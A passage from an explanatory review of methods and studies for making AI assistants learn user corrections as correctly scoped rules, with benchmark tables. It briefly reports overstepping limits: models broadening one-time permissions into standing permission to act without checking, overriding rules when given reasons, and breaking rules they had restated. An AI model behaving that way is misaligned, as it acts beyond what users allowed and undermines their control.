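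Zhou and colleagues tested the system with simulated users, who corrected the agents during a learning phase and then gave no more feedback. One benchmark, ClawArena, involves questions and tasks in a workspace whose files keep changing. The other, part of MemoryArena, involves planning trips. The table shows how often an agent violated at least one of the user's preferences. The middle columns show results for agents that had the rules TellOnce had learned, but only as text.

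| Benchmark and model | No memory | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
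| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

In most rows, writing the corrections down as rules produced most of the improvement. Checking added another 15 or 16 percentage points on ClawArena but very little on the travel tasks, where the agents already followed most rules once they could read them. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena, checking helped more than the rules alone did.

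The remaining violation rates look worse than they are, because an answer counted as a violation if it broke even one preference. An agent that followed each of four applicable preferences 90% of the time would violate at least one in 34% of its answers (1 − 0.9⁴).

However, the measure counts only violations of preferences that apply, so it would mostly miss a rule that an agent applied too widely. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative, which suggests that the rules did little damage elsewhere but doesn't test this directly. The simulated users are another weakness. When Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation with real researchers' corrections, it predicted well when someone would object but identified the underlying preference only 67% of the time.

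Separate tests of the individual steps show more about how the system handled scope. It correctly stored none of the 48 instructions meant for one task, and it held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It faithfully recorded 105 of the 120 instructions that should have lasted. The other 15, or one in eight, were lost or recorded wrongly, even though the researchers had written these instructions to have a definite answer.

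Finding the right rules also gets harder as they accumulate. The system selected 93% of the rules that applied to a task when it had 47 stored, but 80% when it had 497. With 497 stored, 30% of the rules it selected were irrelevant.

Remembered corrections help much less than feedback on the current task, at least in general coding. In another experiment, lessons from 60 earlier tasks raised the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempt at a new task from 37.0 to 38.6. Feedback during the task, without those lessons, raised quality from 37.0 to 62.8.

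### Delivering a rule when it applies

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, also turn corrections into conditional rules, but focus on when the agent sees them. Their system finds the point in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, then shows the rule at similar points in later sessions. For example, an email assistant might not learn that Arden hasn't signed until it opens the client's record. A rule about unsigned clients would then appear right after that step, rather than at the top of a long set of instructions.

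Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system on DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. Each scenario contains corrections about one company and then a task about another, so repeating the correction isn't enough. The simple retrieval system in the table searches old transcripts and pastes in the passages that look relevant.

| What the scenarios test | Scenarios | No memory | Simple retrieval | Full system |
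|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71 | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| Applying a rule only when its condition holds | 12 | 8% | 53% | 95% |
| Keeping a rule within its scope | 8 | 50% | 65% | 96% |
| Handling exceptions | 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Judging how far to generalize | 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |

An agent with no memory passes half of the scope scenarios, because not applying a rule is often the right answer. The scores for exceptions and generalization come from only three scenarios each, so one scenario changes the score by 33 points.

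In one scope scenario, a correction did spread too far. The agent scored 100% without memory, 40% with simple retrieval, and 0% with each of three more elaborate versions of the system. With the full system, it scored 100% again.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor built the system, the benchmark and the scoring rubrics, and compared five successive designs on the same scenarios, so an independent test might well produce a smaller advantage. Each design also added several features at once, so we can't attribute the 40-point gain over simple retrieval to the wording of the rules, their timing or any other single feature.

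When colleagues disagree, the system applies the rule of whoever is asking, or failing that the majority's rule, and otherwise applies neither. This is sensible for formatting preferences, but an organizational norm may bind the person asking whether they like it or not. A manager who wants to copy Arden early, for example, may be the person the rule is meant to stop.

The experiments on both systems mainly tested how software records a correction. Neither experiment compared different ways for people to give the same correction, so the evidence for most advice about wording is indirect.

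### Stating the scope, the exceptions and the occasion

"Don't copy clients on any email until they've signed" is a few words longer than "Don't copy the client on this", but it rules out nearly all the wrong readings. Even without an experiment, the case for using the longer version is strong, because an assistant can't reliably infer a condition that nobody mentioned. TellOnce leaves unclear rules inactive for this reason, and C3PO could train a model to respect a rule's limits only after another model had worked out what they were.

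*From Errors to Rules* (2026) tests explicit boundaries more directly, although software wrote them. The software looked at the cases a model had misclassified and added a rule to the model's prompt. In one task, the model had to label hate speech by a particular dataset's definition, and it kept confusing profanity with attacks on a group. The first added rule counted text as hate speech only if it targeted someone for their identity and included a threat or dehumanizing language. Accuracy rose from 68% to 86.8%. Two later rules dealt with narrower cases, such as insults about characteristics the definition didn't protect. Other datasets define hate speech differently, so the definition was partly a local convention, like an office's idea of what counts as a draft.

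Exceptions can be hard to think of in advance. Until Brook asks where a price list is, the manager may not remember that signed clients expect theirs. Adding exceptions as they come up, as that system did, is easier for people than writing a complete rule on the first day.

One-time permission also needs a clear label. "Go ahead this time, but keep asking about other deletions" gives a system like TellOnce enough information to leave the permission out of its rules. An assistant that writes its own notes is less certain to keep the label. Liang and colleagues found that models often broadened such permissions, and that even narrowly worded notes could lead to unsafe actions. They suggest recording where each memory applies and having the assistant check with the user before it relies on an old preference to do something it can't undo. They didn't test either idea.

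### Giving an example of what is allowed

An example of what is allowed can eliminate more wrong rules than another correction. Six rules fitted the manager's first two corrections, and a third objection to copying Arden on draft prices would eliminate only one of them. If the manager instead says that copying Arden on draft prices will be fine after the contract is signed, that eliminates four. The remaining two are never to copy a client who has yet to sign, and a rule that covers only the two corrected emails. If the manager also says not to copy Arden on this week's delivery schedule, that eliminates the second and leaves the correct rule, which is never to copy a client who has yet to sign.

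By then the manager has practically stated the rule, and stating it at the start would have been quicker. Examples are more useful when people know the right answer in each case but can't explain what the cases have in common.

A contrasting example is even more informative if the learner knows how the teacher chose it. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) gives a case from automatic programming. If a program-writing system can rely on always receiving the smallest counterexample, it can also reject every candidate that a smaller counterexample would have refuted. In an office, the assistant would learn more from an example labeled "this is the closest thing to it that's still fine" than from the same example with no comment.

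Direct tests on language models are less encouraging. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that added examples that did and didn't satisfy a criterion to its written definition. The information a model could recover about the judges' decisions rose only from .046 to .048 bits. More than half of the 236 criteria received no examples, which diluted the average. But even if nearly all the gain came from the rest, their average gain was only about .004 bits. No method of choosing the examples did better than picking arbitrary ones with the same kind of label.

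That experiment started from a definition, so the examples may have had little to add. They could add much more to a bare correction like "Don't copy the client on this". Models can also take contrasting cases into account when a task requires it. In *INDUCTION* (2026), models had to find a logical rule that fitted about eight examples and avoided about two misleading alternatives. GPT-5.2 failed to avoid an alternative in only 0.5% of the 200 problems, and four other strong models did so in 1% to 2.5%. Failures to fit the positive examples were much more common. However, the test had no version without the alternatives, so it can't show how much they helped.

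### Giving the reason

Reasons can help a child work out how far a prohibition extends, and training models on reasons changed how the models generalized. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that every correction should come with a reason.

Decision Context is the closest test of whether giving reasons helps when a model reads corrections in its input, and it found no benefit. Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, and compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tried. They say that a model given the reason for a rule evaluates the rule and sometimes overrides it.

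The two results may be compatible. Training on reasons can change a model's values, while a reason in the prompt is text that it can generate arguments against. The rules in Decision Context also stated when they applied, so a reason could add little about scope. A reason could still help after a vague correction. For example, "A client once took a draft figure for an offer" suggests that the risk is with clients who haven't signed, and it would help with a case the manager never thought of, such as a draft sent through a shared folder. No experiment seems to have tested whether reasons help when corrections don't state their scope.

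An employer who wants strict compliance should therefore state the rule and its limits first, rather than rely on the reason to convey them. If the employer wants the assistant to use judgment, they may accept that it will sometimes override the rule.

### Saying that a local norm exists

A manager could also tell the assistant, in one sentence at the start, that the team has its own rules about clients and that past emails show some of them. In the group chats, a hint that a norm might exist greatly improved the two strongest models' replies but did little for most of the others. Such a hint might also lead the assistant to mistake coincidences for rules, and nobody has tested one together with corrections.

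### Restating the rule and asking questions

After a correction, an assistant could reply, "So I should leave clients off every email until they sign?" The manager could then fix a wrong rule before it does harm. Of TellOnce's 120 rules, 105 were faithful, which suggests that managers would have something to fix fairly often. But the experiment used model judges and never showed a rule to the person who had given the correction, so it didn't test this kind of check. A correct restatement also doesn't guarantee compliance, since agents in the diagnostic repeated rules in their plans and then broke them.

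Agents rarely ask for clarification unprompted. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to do so in about 3% of turns. Asking more often would not always be better, because many turns need no clarification.

Whether an assistant should ask a question depends on how much the answer could improve its decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a client should be left off an email. Wrongly copying the client would take 100 minutes to put right, and wrongly leaving them off would take five. An assistant that can't ask should leave the client off, because it would lose an average of 4.5 minutes (0.9 × 5) that way and 10 minutes (0.1 × 100) by copying them. A question that settles the matter would therefore save at most 4.5 minutes on average. If both mistakes took five minutes to fix, the assistant should copy the client, and asking would save at most half a minute on average (0.1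 × 5). *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to assistants that can ask only a limited number of questions.

An agent can get an answer from a user and still misinterpret it. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask more useful questions, describes a user who wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The original model pasted the phrase into a flight search, which failed. The trained model correctly interpreted it as a request to use the same airline for every flight and chose a suitable trip. The researchers selected this example, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

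Tests of clarifying questions also tend to make the questions easy for the user to answer. In *Rational Clarification*, the simulated user knows exactly what they meant. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the simulated user answers from a list of preferences that resolve the ambiguity, and tells the assistant to use its best judgment if the list doesn't cover a question. A real manager may follow a norm for years without putting it into words. If asked "Does this apply to all clients?", they might say yes and remember a week later that Brook is an exception. A question about a particular email, such as "Would you copy Brook on this price list?", is probably easier to answer correctly, though these studies don't compare the two kinds of question.

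### Trying cases just outside the rule

The manager can find out which of the six rules the assistant has learned by asking it to draft emails about Arden's delivery schedule, Brook's price list and Arden's draft prices after signing. Three more emails about Arden's current draft prices would reveal almost nothing.

TellOnce gives some evidence that this kind of testing catches errors. Its compiler wrote checks for 11 rules, and three of those checks failed on at least one of the generated examples. A system that skipped the test would have used the faulty checks. The scope scenario in DC-Bench supports the same conclusion, since three versions of the system would have looked like steady improvements to anyone who tested only whether agents followed their corrections.

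Testing the assistant on drafts is better than reading its notes, because a note's wording predicted harm poorly. But a draft written minutes after the correction can draw on the whole conversation. To test what the assistant will do next month, the manager has to try the same cases in a new session.

### Effort and interruptions

Most corrections don't justify spending much time on all of this. In Tang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer, and just 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Spelling out the exceptions to a rule about sign-offs could take longer than fixing a few emails. The effort makes more sense for a rule that comes up every day, or for one where a single mistake could lose a contract. The 11 hard-to-reverse cases happened while developers were watching closely enough to object, so an assistant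 that works unsupervised may need more careful instructions.

Software can take over some of the work, but this takes extra computation. Decision Context used about 25,000 tokens to turn a session's corrections into rules. It then used about 6,250 fewer tokens per task than simple retrieval did, so it made up for the initial 25,000 after four tasks. TellOnce adds model calls to every task to select, check and revise, and Zhou and colleagues don't equalize computation between it and the methods they compare it with.

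People also differ in how much they want an assistant to ask. *PrefIx* (2026), a benchmark of how agents adapt to their users, includes users who want all the questions in one message, some who want the agent to get on with the job, and some who want to approve each step. An assistant that asks too often may provoke the correction that is most dangerous to overgeneralize. Liang and colleagues' models turned remarks such as "You don't need to keep asking me" into standing permission to act without checking.
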